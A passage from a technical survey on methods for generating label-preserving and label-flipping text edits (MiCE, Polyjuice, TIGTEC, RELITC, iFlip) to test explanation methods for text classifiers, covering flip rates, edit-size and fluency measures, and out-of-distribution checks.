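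One of the edits shows why it helps to keep editing only until the classifier's label flips. MiCE changed the rating at the end of a favourable review from "7/10" to "4/10", and the label switched to negative, although the rest of the review was still full of praise. A person asked to make the review negative would probably have rewritten the praise. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with human editors on 76 reviews and found that they changed similar shares of the words (17.9% for MiCE and 14.9% for the humans), but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the humans had changed. The rating edit is a useful test case because the tester knows which change flipped the label, and a good explanation of the negative label has to give "4/10" a high score. Continuation would have deleted the original rating within its first few steps, but OPT would have written a low one only by luck.

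### Polyjuice, TIGTEC and RELITC

Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues published in 2021, is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of original and edited sentences. It writes without using the classifier, which only filters the finished sentences, as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. The user picks a type of edit with a control code and can mark the place with a blank. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight codes, including negation, insertion, deletion and the reordering of phrases. *AutoCAD* (2022) objects that people still have to label the output, because Polyjuice doesn't aim for a particular label. This is a serious drawback for producing training data, but a contrastivity test needs only the predicted label, which the classifier supplies. A smaller problem is that Polyjuice sometimes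 leaves words like "BLANK" or "EMPTY" in its sentences. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports having to remove them.

Lacking a target is a disadvantage. *TIGTEC* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2023) tested several methods on the same 1,000 film reviews of up to 100 words.

| Method | Flip rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice (negation code) | 60.8% | 72.2% |
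| MiCE | 99.6% | 18.0% |
| CLOSS | 97.3% | 2.3% |
| TIGTEC, words ranked by attention | 98.2% | 4.2% |
| TIGTEC, words ranked by SHAP | 92.7% | 4.5% |

An edit that changes 72% of a review produces a nearly new review. In *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, Gilo and Markovitch (2024) also found large edits for Polyjuice, averaging between 56% and 80% of the words in single sentences. These averages somewhat overstate the size of Polyjuice's edits, because they substituted a text from the training data whenever Polyjuice failed to flip the label. For MiCE, they measured 26% to 32% on four collections of reviews and tweets, which is more than Ross and colleagues reported for film reviews.

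TIGTEC, the method that Bhan and colleagues propose, makes much smaller edits because it replaces one word at a time. It ranks the words either by SHAP or by attention, a set of weights inside the classifier that determine how much each token contributes to the next layer. It masks each of the four highest-ranked words in turn, and a BERT-type model suggests 50 replacements for each. Every candidate $\tilde{x}$ then gets the score

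$$p(y'\mid\tilde{x})-0.3\,d(x,\tilde{x}),$$

where $p(y'\mid\tilde{x})$ is the classifier's probability for the target label and $d$ is the difference in meaning from the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program continues from the best candidate until the label flips. The reviews averaged 57 tokens, so an edit of 4.2% is two or three words. CLOSS also replaces individual words and changes even fewer, but it needs access to the classifier's internal calculations.

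TIGTEC accepts an edit only if the target label's probability is at least 0.15 above an even split, or 0.65 with two labels. The same rule would be easy to add to continuation and would remove the narrowest flips.

Betti, Abrate and colleagues (2023), in *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals*, kept the general plan of MiCE but replaced T5 with BERT. Their method, RELITC, writes one token per gap and fills the gaps in order of certainty. For each gap $i$, it computes the entropy

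$$H_i=-\sum_w p_i(w)\log p_i(w),$$

where $p_i(w)$ is BERT's probability for word $w$. A gap with one word at 0.9 and another at 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33, while a gap with four equally likely words has 1.39. RELITC fills the first of these gaps, runs BERT again, and then has more context for the harder one. The gain over left-to-right filling was small. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, BERT's average loss on the edited text was 4.6% higher than on the original with this order, and 7.5% higher with left-to-right filling.

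RELITC makes smaller edits than MiCE but fails more often. On the Yelp reviews, it changed 12.4% of the words, compared with 23.9% for MiCE, and flipped 94.3% of the labels, compared with 99.9%. On tweets classified as sexist or non-sexist, RELITC flipped 78.4% of the labels, compared with 98.3% for MiCE. The edit-size averages include only successful edits, so part of RELITC's advantage on the tweets may come from failing on the difficult ones.

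RELITC also did better in one direction, flipping 97.2% of the labels from sexist to non-sexist but only 75% the other way. Only 15% of the tweets in the collection were sexist, so BERT had few examples of sexist tweets to learn from. This result and the detector study both suggest that a tester should count the pairs in each direction before trusting an average.

### Telling a large model that its edit failed

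MiCE and RELITC require a separate training run for each task. A large instructed model needs only a prompt, but it has no information about what the classifier has learned. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, found that prompted models wrote natural sentences that often failed to flip the label. One of the methods they tested, FIZLE, prompts a model for a minimal edit that changes the label. The model may turn a favourable review into a clearly unfavourable one without flipping the label if the classifier relies mainly on the rating.

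*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, January 2026) introduces iFlip, a method that gives the language model several attempts at an edit. The model writes an edit, and the classifier labels it. If the label is still not the intended one, the model receives the failed edit with feedback and tries again, for up to five more rounds. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its label, a list of words that an explainer such as SHAP identifies as important, or the model's own written critique. A combined version uses all three.

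The table gives the flip rates when Llama 3.3 70B edits the text and BERT classifiers label it. IMDb contains film reviews, and AG News contains news items on four topics. SNLI contains sentence pairs, and the classifier decides whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. CGG is a single prompt that names important words. Causal What-Ifs revises its edits over several rounds without feedback from outside the model.

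| Method | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise edited | SNLI, hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 92.4% | 41.6% | 40.2% | 53.4% |
| CGG | 88.7% | 52.6% | 30.7% | 27.1% |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2% | 63.6% | 37.2% | 42.0% |
| iFlip, confidence | 99.6% | 89.0% | 58.0% | 64.2% |
| iFlip, SHAP | 99.6% | 86.0% | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| iFlip, written critique | 99.6% | 90.0% | 56.6% | 68.0% |
| iFlip, combined | 100% | 97.5% | 59.2% | 60.2% |

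For film reviews, the model needed an average of only 0.01 extra rounds after the first prompt. Extra rounds help most on AG News, where the best version of iFlip more than doubles FIZLE's flip rate. On SNLI, six attempts with the best feedback still fail to flip the label for about 40% of the premises. The three generators in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and a current model would probably do better on the first attempt. But a more capable model would still lack information about which odd cues a particular classifier relies on, so feedback should remain useful.

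The loop should stop as soon as the label flips. With a smaller generator, OLMo 2 7B, and confidence feedback, the flip rate on IMDb fell from 96.4% to 67.7% when the loop continued through all five rounds, because later revisions undid earlier flips.

The main drawback of iFlip for testing explanations is the size of its edits. Wang and colleagues measured size by similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1. With Llama, the similarity was 0.88 to 0.90 on IMDb but only 0.46 to 0.53 on AG News. They also report that the models often rephrased whole sentences instead of changing the words named in the feedback, which has the same drawbacks as free paraphrase. Similarity drops faster after the fourth round, so they suggest three or four rounds when closeness to the original matters. A tester could also adopt LIME-LLM's rule that the model must copy all unmasked words exactly, and use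 a program to reject edits that break it.

### Choosing between continuation and infilling

The methods ask for very different things from the tester.

| Method | Position of the edit | Words changed | Most generations per document | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Always the end | Up to 50% | 250 for 100 tokens | Predicted labels |
| MiCE | Anywhere | 17–33% on average | 420 | Gradients, documents for training T5 |
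| TIGTEC | Anywhere | 4–9% on average | Depends on how many words it replaces | Attention weights, or probabilities for SHAP |
| RELITC | Anywhere | 12–29% on average | 60 | Gradients or probabilities, documents for training BERT |
| iFlip | Anywhere | Often whole sentences | 6, plus any written critiques | Predicted labels, or probabilities for confidence feedback |

MiCE needs up to 840 model calls per document. The first round starts from one document and needs up to 60 generations (four mask sizes with 15 versions each). The second and third rounds each start from three versions and need up to 180. The classifier then has to label all 420 versions, which doubles the number of calls. Gilo and Markovitch estimate 1,080 calls because they count 180 generations in the first round too. MiCE took about 15 seconds per film review. RELITC was faster than MiCE on all four collections in its study,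 and the difference was largest on the tweets about sexism, where RELITC took 0.5 seconds and MiCE took 12.

For a commercial detector that returns only a label, continuation and iFlip are the realistic choices from this list. Continuation was a reasonable choice for the detector study because it leaves the beginning of the document unchanged, so the tester knows which words are shared, and because it works with a small model on an ordinary computer. When the tester has the classifier and documents to train on, infilling is usually better because it can flip the label with a much smaller edit and can also test documents whose decisive words come first.

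### Masks that favour the explainer under test

TIGTEC and RELITC can both use SHAP to choose which words to replace. This makes editing efficient, but it would be a mistake to use the resulting pairs to compare SHAP with other explainers.

Suppose SHAP and LIME each find the decisive word in 70 out of 100 documents, with 49 documents in common. If SHAP is used to choose which words to mask, and the label flips only when the decisive word is masked, the search yields 70 pairs and leaves out the 30 documents on which SHAP was wrong. Suppose also that an explainer that finds the decisive word in the original also finds its replacement in the edited version. SHAP then passes on all 70 pairs and LIME on 49, so SHAP scores 100% and LIME 70%, although they are equally accurate across the 100 documents.

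MiCE uses gradients to choose where to place its masks, so its pairs don't directly favour LIME, SHAP or Anchors, but they would favour an explainer that uses gradients, such as Integrated Gradients. As with label-preserving edits, it is safest to pick the positions at random and give every explainer the same pairs.

In the tuning runs for TIGTEC, Bhan and colleagues found that editing randomly chosen words flipped the label almost as often as editing the words SHAP had ranked highest (92.0% versus 95.6% on average). The random edits were larger, changing 9.4% of the words rather than 4.4%. Each run used only 20 reviews, so these averages are rough, but an edit of 9% is still much smaller than most of those from MiCE.

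For iFlip, the explainer seems to add almost nothing. Averaged over the four tasks in the table, OLMo 2 7B flipped 75% of the labels without feedback, 78% when the feedback listed the words that SHAP ranked highest, and 80% when it listed random words. It flipped 81% when the only feedback was the classifier's confidence. A tester can therefore leave explainers out of the editing loop without flipping fewer labels.

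In one design, each explainer should place its own masks. The tester masks each explainer's highest-ranked words, has the same generator replace them, and measures how much of the document has to change before the label flips. A better ranking should flip the label with a smaller edit. Documents that never flip must count against the explainer that placed the masks, since excluding those documents would bring back the bias in the example above.

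## Checking whether the label was kept or flipped

The tester has to check whether an edit changed the label, whatever method produced the edit. This takes one comparison, but a document has more than one label, and a tester who compares the wrong ones will use the edit in the wrong test.

### Three labels for one document

The classifier produces the predicted label, a careful human reader determines the true label, and the instructions to the generator specify the requested label. Suppose a tester asks for an edit that keeps a film review positive, and the generator writes "the acting is dreadfully good". The requested and true labels are both positive, but a classifier that associates "dreadfully" with negative reviews may predict negative.

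The requested label only records which label the edit was meant to have, so the tester can ignore it once the edit exists. The other two labels can each stay the same or change. In the table, the original review is "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful", and both labels are positive.

| Edited review | Predicted label | True label | Test that can use the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story is thin, but the acting is wonderful. | Same | Same | Continuity |
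| The plot is thin, and the acting is far from wonderful. | Same | Changed | Continuity |
| The plot is thin, but the acting is dreadfully good. | Changed | Same | Contrastivity |
| The plot is thin, but the acting is dreadful. | Changed | Changed | Contrastivity |

Which test a pair belongs to depends only on the predicted label, because an explanation is about the classifier's decision. A classifier that overlooks "far from" gets the second row wrong, but an explainer that names "wonderful" in both versions describes that mistake correctly.

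Other uses of edited text depend on the true label. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* tests whether a toxicity classifier reacts to mentions of a religion or another identity. A change in the classifier's output is evidence of a fault only if the true label stayed the same. The study therefore left out toxic comments, since removing a slur can make a comment harmless. Human raters found that the true label stayed the same in 96.3% of the edits by a large language model and 88.8% of those by Polyjuice. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Truth or Twist?* that edits used as extra training data should instead change the true label, while edits that explain a classifier should change its prediction.

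Sometimes there is no clear true label. In the detector study, T5 inserts machine-written text into every variant, including those of human-written answers. If a person wrote 99 words and T5 wrote one, most people would still call the answer human-written. If OPT wrote the last 40 words, neither "human" nor "machine" is accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues avoid the problem by checking only the predicted label and, when measuring continuity, comparing only the words that both versions share.

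Ordinary topics can blur in the same way. In an example from *Truth or Twist?*, Llama 3 70B had to turn a sports report into a business report. It inserted "stock market" and "National Exchange" but kept the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson and the 2-0 win over the New York Mets. The result makes sense as neither a sports report nor a business report, but a classifier will still label it.

### The basic check and the flip rate

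Write $f(x)$ for the predicted label of the original document and $f(\tilde{x})$ for that of the edited one. The edit is label-preserving if $f(\tilde{x})=f(x)$ and label-flipping otherwise. Over $N$ documents with one edit each, the flip rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\,[f(\tilde{x}_i)\neq f(x_i)],$$

where the bracketed term counts as 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. Subtracting the flip rate from 1 gives the share of edits that kept the label.

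Published flip rates do not all measure this quantity. *Truth or Twist?* compares the label of the edited text with the true label of the original. That suits its purpose, but it would be a bad measure for testing explanations, because any original the classifier mislabeled could count as a flip. DetectGPT mislabels 26% of the documents in the detector study, so a generator that returned every document unchanged would have a flip rate of about 26% by this measure.

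With more than two labels, a flip may also produce a label other than the requested one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, distinguish between changing the label at all and reaching the requested one. If the generator is asked to turn a travel text into a sports text and the classifier labels the result "health", the edit meets only the first standard. That is enough for a contrastivity test, which needs only some change of label.

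*MACRO* also reports that language models sometimes return the original text unchanged. These copies rightly lower the flip rate, but they pass the label-preserving check. Testers therefore have to remove them before measuring how often a generator keeps the label.

The flip rate also depends on the number of attempts allowed. The iFlip study by Wang and colleagues measures flip@k, the share of documents whose label flips at least once within $k$ rounds. A generator that reaches 90% after six attempts may be weaker than one that reaches 80% on its first attempt.

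### How often large models do what they are asked

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten language models label texts, edit them to flip their own labels, and then label the edited versions. With a plain prompt, the smallest model, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, flipped 3% of its labels on film reviews, while a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model flipped 94%. On sentence pairs, the rates ranged from 21% to 95%. Flip rates rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Stronger models have appeared since these were released in 2024, but small local models are still common in this kind of testing because they are cheap.

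Model size predicts success less reliably when the model has to flip another classifier's label. In the iFlip study, Qwen3 32B flipped 16% of a BERT classifier's labels on news items with a single prompt, while OLMo 2 7B flipped 31% with the same one. The larger model's edits stayed much closer in meaning to the original text (a similarity of 0.86 against 0.58), which probably explains the difference.

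*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of asking for small edits. Seven models predicted from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each model then had to change those details so that its own answer would flip. When the prompt didn't mention size, the models succeeded in 97% of cases on average, usually by changing far more than necessary. When it asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate fell to 36%, because most edits were too small to change the model's answer. In a similar task with house prices, DeepSeek-R1 70B succeeded 21% of the time, and telling it to predict its own answers first raised this only to 23%.

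A tester who asks for a minimal edit that flips the label will therefore get many edits that keep it. The tester should sort each edit by the label the classifier gives it, regardless of the request. When the classifier is a chat model, it also has to label the edited text in a new conversation. Mayne and colleagues insist on this because the earlier answer could otherwise influence the new one.

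There is less evidence on requests to keep a label, and most of it concerns whether the text kept its meaning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) had GPT-5.1 compare written-out reasoning with paraphrases of it, and the model judged 98% of the science paraphrases, 93% of the mathematics paraphrases and 92% of the logic paraphrases to be equivalent. These rates are encouraging for a classifier of topics or opinions, but they mean little for a detector of machine-generated text, because a machine's paraphrase of a human answer can keep the meaning and still change the label from human-written to machine-written.

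### Limiting the change in probability

A label can stay the same while the classifier becomes much less sure of it. Suppose the classifier gives the original review a 0.93 probability of being positive. One edit lowers this to 0.91 and another to 0.55. Both keep the label, but after the second edit the classifier is close to changing its mind. A stricter check accepts an edit only if

$$|\,p(y\mid\tilde{x})-p(y\mid x)\,|\le\varepsilon,$$

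where $y$ is the predicted label of the original and $\varepsilon$ is a limit the tester chooses. With a limit of 0.05, the first edit passes and the second fails.

When a probability is close to 1, a small drop can reflect a large change in the classifier's confidence. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 means that its estimated chance of being wrong has risen tenfold. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, show this better. They fall by 2.3 in this case, but by only 0.4 when the probability drops from 0.6 to 0.5. A limit on the change in log-odds is therefore better for a classifier that is nearly always very confident.

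For label-flipping edits, the corresponding rule requires a minimum margin beyond the decision threshold, as in TIGTEC. Neither rule can be used with a commercial detector that returns only a label.

### Asking an unsteady classifier more than once

Suppose DetectGPT, whose results vary between runs, labels a document "machine" in 70% of runs, and an edit doesn't change that rate. If the tester runs DetectGPT once on each version, the labels will differ with probability $2\times0.7\times0.3=0.42$, and the harmless edit will look like a flip.

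Taking the majority label over several runs reduces the problem slowly. The majority labels for the two versions still differ 27% of the time with five runs per version, and 9.5% of the time with 15. For DetectGPT, 15 runs on both versions take only 27 seconds.

A tester can also compare how often each label occurs and leave out the unclear cases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) does this for the behaviour of language models, such as whether a model misstates a function's range after someone renames its parameters. It counts an edit as having an effect if the rate of the behaviour changes by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the rate changes by at most 15. It draws no test cases from the range in between. A tester could use the same limits to sort edits into flipped, kept and undecided.

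For most documents, a few runs of the classifier should be enough, with more added only where the answers disagree. Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 different wordings, with random sampling. Its answers varied only in a narrow band around the point where it switches from one answer to the other, and 91.4% of its failed flips failed under all 50 wordings.

### Who decides the true label

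A tester who also wants to know the true label, for example to see whether the explainers do worse on the classifier's mistakes, needs human readers or a second model to judge it. The choice of judge can change the result considerably. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues had several models label the same edited texts and compared the flip rates with those from a 90-person study. The table shows the rates for edits by Llama 3 70B, calculated from the differences they report. RoBERTa is closely related to BERT, and both were trained on the dataset in question.

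| Judge | AG News | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 42% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B, which wrote the edits | 63% | 86% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 83% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 64% | 85% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 53% | 74% | 70% |
| BERT | 46% | 79% | 69% |
| RoBERTa | 43% | 79% | 63% |

On AG News, the flip rate for the same edits was 43% or 66%, depending on the judge. BERT and RoBERTa were the furthest from the human result there, although they were the most accurate judges on ordinary news items, so high accuracy on ordinary text evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement on edited text. Across all the generators, models from a different family that had not been trained on the dataset most often came closest to the human result, but even the best judge was off by an average of 22.78 percentage points.

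The human figures are also imperfect. People labelled only 45 edits for each generator and dataset, so the margin of error on a rate of 64% is about 14 points. Their instructions also described the task as simulating a model's behaviour, which confuses the true label with the predicted one. Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed people on SNLI, where the human flip rate is 100%.

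This disagreement doesn't affect the basic check for an explanation test, which compares the classifier's label for the edited text with its label for the original, whether or not people agree with either label. A judge model is a poor substitute for running the classifier. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a weaker and a stronger language model predicted another model's answers to reworded questions. When the questions had added background facts and the judges saw no explanation, the stronger judge had an overall accuracy of 62.7% and the weaker one 40.5%.

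Judges also disagree about whether an edit kept the meaning, though less. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) had two models judge the same 250 Claude paraphrases of people's tweets. GPT-4.1 marked six as having lost the original meaning, and Gemini 2.0 Flash marked 20. Before relying on a judge, a tester should label perhaps 50 edits by hand and see how often the judge agrees.

### What the filter removes

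Rejecting every edit that flips the label also changes which documents the continuity test covers. For example, a tester might make one edit to each of 100 documents and group the documents by how confident the classifier originally was in its label.

| Original probability of the predicted label | Candidates | Label kept | Label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
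| Below 0.7 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 15 |

Documents the classifier is least certain about make up 15% of the candidates but only 7% of the accepted pairs, because a small edit rarely pushes a confident prediction across the decision threshold. The test therefore mostly covers documents on which the classifier's prediction is stable.

This can make an explainer look more stable than it is. Suppose the average agreement between its explanations before and after the edit is 0.8 in the top group, 0.6 in the middle and 0.3 at the bottom. The average over the 85 accepted pairs is 0.72, but it would be 0.68 if every document had supplied one accepted pair and the group averages had stayed the same. The gap grows with the share of uncertain documents, so an explainer may seem more stable on one classifier than on another only because the filter removed more of the difficult cases.

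The tester can keep generating edits until every document has one that passes. This restores the mix of documents, but uncertain documents will then tend to contribute their mildest edits. Reporting the score separately for each confidence group, along with the number of rejected edits, is more informative.

The rejected edits, which flip the label, are also useful. In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) used minimal label-flipping edits to train a small classifier to imitate a large one. They show that in logistic regression, a simple type of classifier, the information an example gives about the classifier's weights is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. This product is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and less than 0.05 at 0.95. In an experiment with points on a plane, a small network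 trained on ten ordinary points and their ten flipped counterparts matched the large network's decision boundary better than one trained on 20 ordinary points.

The label filter therefore removes some of the texts that show most clearly where the classifier's prediction changes. A tester can move them to the contrastivity test instead of deleting them. A text and a one-word infill of it that flipped the label make a better pair for that test than most pairs produced by continuation, because the two versions are nearly identical.

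### The same label for different reasons

The most serious weakness of the label check is that a classifier can give two documents the same label for different reasons. An edit may replace the original reason for the label or add a second one. A faithful explanation should then change, but a continuity test will count that change as a fault.

A classifier might give a review a 0.95 probability of being positive if it contains at least one word of strong praise, and 0.5 otherwise. The original review is "The plot is familiar, and the acting is wonderful", and the generator replaces "familiar" with "superb". The label stays positive and the probability stays at 0.95. In the original, both leave-one-out and SHAP give "wonderful" a score of 0.45. In the edited version, either word of praise would be enough on its own, so leave-one-out gives "wonderful" zero and SHAP gives it 0.225. Both explainers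 have described the classifier correctly by their own rules, but a stability test penalizes them because their scores changed. The same test would give a perfect score to an explainer that ignored the change and gave "wonderful" 0.45 in both versions.

Similarly, a detector might label an answer as human because it opens with "Hi!". If an edit makes a later sentence incoherent, the detector may rely on the incoherence instead and still predict "human". The greeting should then have lower importance, even though it is in both versions.

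Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They call the label filter "just a proxy for similarity from the detector's perspective" and conclude that their continuity scores may understate how well the explanations agree. Replacing one token in an answer of 50 to 150 words usually doesn't change the grounds for the decision, so the average effect is probably modest. But the effect may differ between explainers. When the grounds do change, an explainer that correctly reflects the change gets a lower continuity score than one whose explanations hardly ever change, so the problem could affect the ranking as well as the scores.

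A limit on the change in probability filters out some of these cases. If an edit removes the main evidence for a label without replacing it, the probability will usually drop and the edit will fail the check. The limit doesn't help when new evidence makes up for what was lost, or when the classifier's confidence is already at its maximum. In the "superb" example the probability doesn't change, so the edit would pass even with a limit of zero. A very strict limit also favours edits to words that don't affect the classifier's output, which makes the test easier.

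A more direct check is to replace the same words in both versions and compare how the classifier's output changes. If the tester replaces "wonderful" with "ordinary" in both reviews, the probability falls to 0.5 for the original but stays at 0.95 for the edited version, which shows that the classifier no longer depends on "wonderful" there. Twenty such replacements would take only 40 runs of the classifier per pair. But choosing pairs this way could favour LIME and SHAP, which also rely on changing words, over explainers that use gradients.

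## Checking that the edit is small, fluent and familiar to the classifier

An edit can pass the label check and still be too large or too strange for the test. Testers therefore also measure how much of the text changed, and they use a language model and, where possible, the classifier to measure how normal the result is.

### Four measures on one short review

The review "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful." has 11 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. Three possible edits are to replace "plot" with "story", to replace "plot" with the random word "fern", and to insert "not" before "wonderful".

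Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ tokens of text $a$ and the first $j$ tokens of text $b$. Starting from $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$, a program fills in a table of distances with the rule

$$D(i,j)=\min\{D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+\mathbf{1}[a_i\neq b_j]\}.$$

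Each of the three edits has a distance of 1. Dividing by the length of the original gives the share of tokens changed, here 1/11 or 9%. (Comparing the texts position by position would overstate the third edit, because "not" pushes the last two tokens one place to the right.)

Testers use cosine similarity to compare meaning. A model turns each text into a sentence embedding, which is a list of numbers, often the average of the numbers it computes for the individual tokens. The similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is

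$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The crudest embedding is a list of word counts, and it makes the calculation possible by hand. In the original review, "the" and "is" occur twice and seven other tokens occur once, so $u\cdot u=4+4+7=15$. Replacing "plot" gives 14/15, or 0.93, whichever word takes its place. Inserting "not" gives $15/\sqrt{15\times 16}$, or 0.97. A neural embedding can reflect that "story" is closer to "plot" than "fern" is, but it also tends to put a sentence near its negation, since the two share almost all their words.

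Perplexity measures fluency. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a text with $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Bigr).$$

The negated sum is the text's negative log-likelihood. Suppose it averages 3.0 per token for the original review, giving a perplexity of 20.1. Suppose also that "story" is half as likely as "plot" in that position, that "fern" is a thousandth as likely, and that neither substitution changes the probabilities of later tokens. For the third edit, suppose "not" has a probability of 0.05 and halves the probability of "wonderful".

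| Edit | Edit distance | Tokens changed | Cosine similarity (word counts) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "story" for "plot" | 1 | 9% | 0.93 | 21.4 |
| "fern" for "plot" | 1 | 9% | 0.93 | 37.6 |
| "not" inserted | 1 | 9% | 0.97 | 21.3 |

Perplexity is the only measure in the table that distinguishes "fern" from "story". No measure marks "not" as a risky edit, although it reverses the reviewer's opinion of the acting, so the tester has to rely on the label check to detect that change.

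Perplexity also becomes less sensitive as documents get longer. In a 100-token review with the same average, "fern" would raise it only from 20.1 to 21.5. For one-word edits, a better measure is the change in total negative log-likelihood, which is 6.9 for "fern" at any length. The tester should compute this change with a different model from the generator, because the generator assigns high probability to its own words.

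### A limit taken from the original texts

A perplexity of 37.6 means little to a tester who doesn't know what is normal for film reviews. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, took their limit from the original texts. Their classifier was Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google that can also compute how likely a text is. They calculated the negative log-likelihood of 200 originals and set the limit $q$ at the 99th percentile, which only the most unusual 1% exceed. The out-of-distribution rate of $N$ edited texts is then

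$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\,[\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde{x}_i)>q].$$

About 1% of ordinary texts should fall beyond the limit. But the limit depends on the two or three strangest originals, so a different sample of 200 could easily put anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6% of ordinary texts beyond it. Small differences between rates therefore mean little.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh replaced between 10% and 50% of the tokens in each text, choosing those an explainer ranked highest. They generated the replacements with GPT-J and two sizes of Pythia, which they had trained to fill in masked text so that it fits a given label. The table gives the out-of-distribution rates on SST-2 for an instruction-tuned Gemma-2b as released and for one they fine-tuned on that dataset. The ranges cover six explainers.

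| Replacement | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.7–1.7% | 0.7–1.4% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.8–2.6% | 0.4–1.0% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 5.2–10.9% | 0.4–2.4% |
| Deletion | 19.9–83.8% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Words left in but hidden from the classifier's attention | 62.6–80.9% | 0–0.1% |
| Mask token | 93.3–99.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 97.3–100% | 0.6–3.4% |

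For the instruction-tuned model, the generators have a clear advantage. The largest generator did worse than the others, so greater size doesn't guarantee more familiar text. The range for deletion is wide because the damage depends on which words are removed. The rates above 90% are not very surprising, since a model will give a tiny probability to a placeholder that rarely or never appeared in the ordinary text it was trained on. These rates mean that the text is improbable, but the classifier may still label it correctly.

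Fine-tuning probably left the test unable to detect the damage done by mask tokens. In the right-hand column, about 1% of the real reviews lie beyond the limit but at most 0.5% of the masked ones do, which would make a review full of placeholders more normal than a real one. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude instead that fine-tuned classifiers are more resilient to damaged text, which would favour simple edits. With this classifier, how they replaced the words also made little difference to their ranking of explainers.

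Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, found this kind of blindness in RoBERTa classifiers. They mixed in texts from a different source, such as long IMDb reviews for a classifier trained on short SST-2 texts, and tried to pick them out by their distance from the nearest class average,

$$\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

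Here $z$ is the text's embedding, $\mu_c$ is the average embedding for label $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much embeddings normally vary. With the limit set to accept 95% of the ordinary texts, the check accepted 30% of the foreign texts using embeddings from before fine-tuning and 81% using embeddings from after it. The fine-tuned embeddings had lost information about sentence length and word order, which matters little for classifying opinions. A check based on perplexity under a version of GPT-2 trained on the ordinary texts accepted 66% of the foreign texts, so it is also weak. A tester who knows which base model the classifier started from can use that model's embeddings instead of the fine-tuned ones.

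### Does a classifier need fluent text?

Unfamiliar text is a problem only if it makes the classifier's output misleading. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) give reasons to think it does in *Robust Infidelity*. They masked the most important words in four collections of texts and tracked the embeddings inside BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Masking two words moved the embeddings far outside the region of the training data in SST-2 texts, which averaged 12 tokens, but made little difference in Wikipedia comments, which averaged 97.

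In one of their examples, a classifier gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered it to 71.7%. Masking "The" as well raised it to 86.0%, and then masking "and" raised it to 94.8%, so the classifier rated a row of placeholders followed by "words" as clearly positive. Masking also affected classifiers of similar accuracy differently. On the Wikipedia comments, the RoBERTa classifier kept its label on 86% of the texts however many words Crothers and colleagues masked, but the BERT classifier did so on only 9%. RoBERTa's behaviour is partly sensible, because 91% of the comments were harmless and masking words doesn't make a harmless comment toxic.

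Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain how unfamiliar inputs affect importance scores by imagining a BERT classifier trained on single words from a dictionary of positive and negative terms. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token. The classifier has learned nothing about this input, but every importance score depends on its output for it, so the scores partly reflect the classifier's random starting weights.

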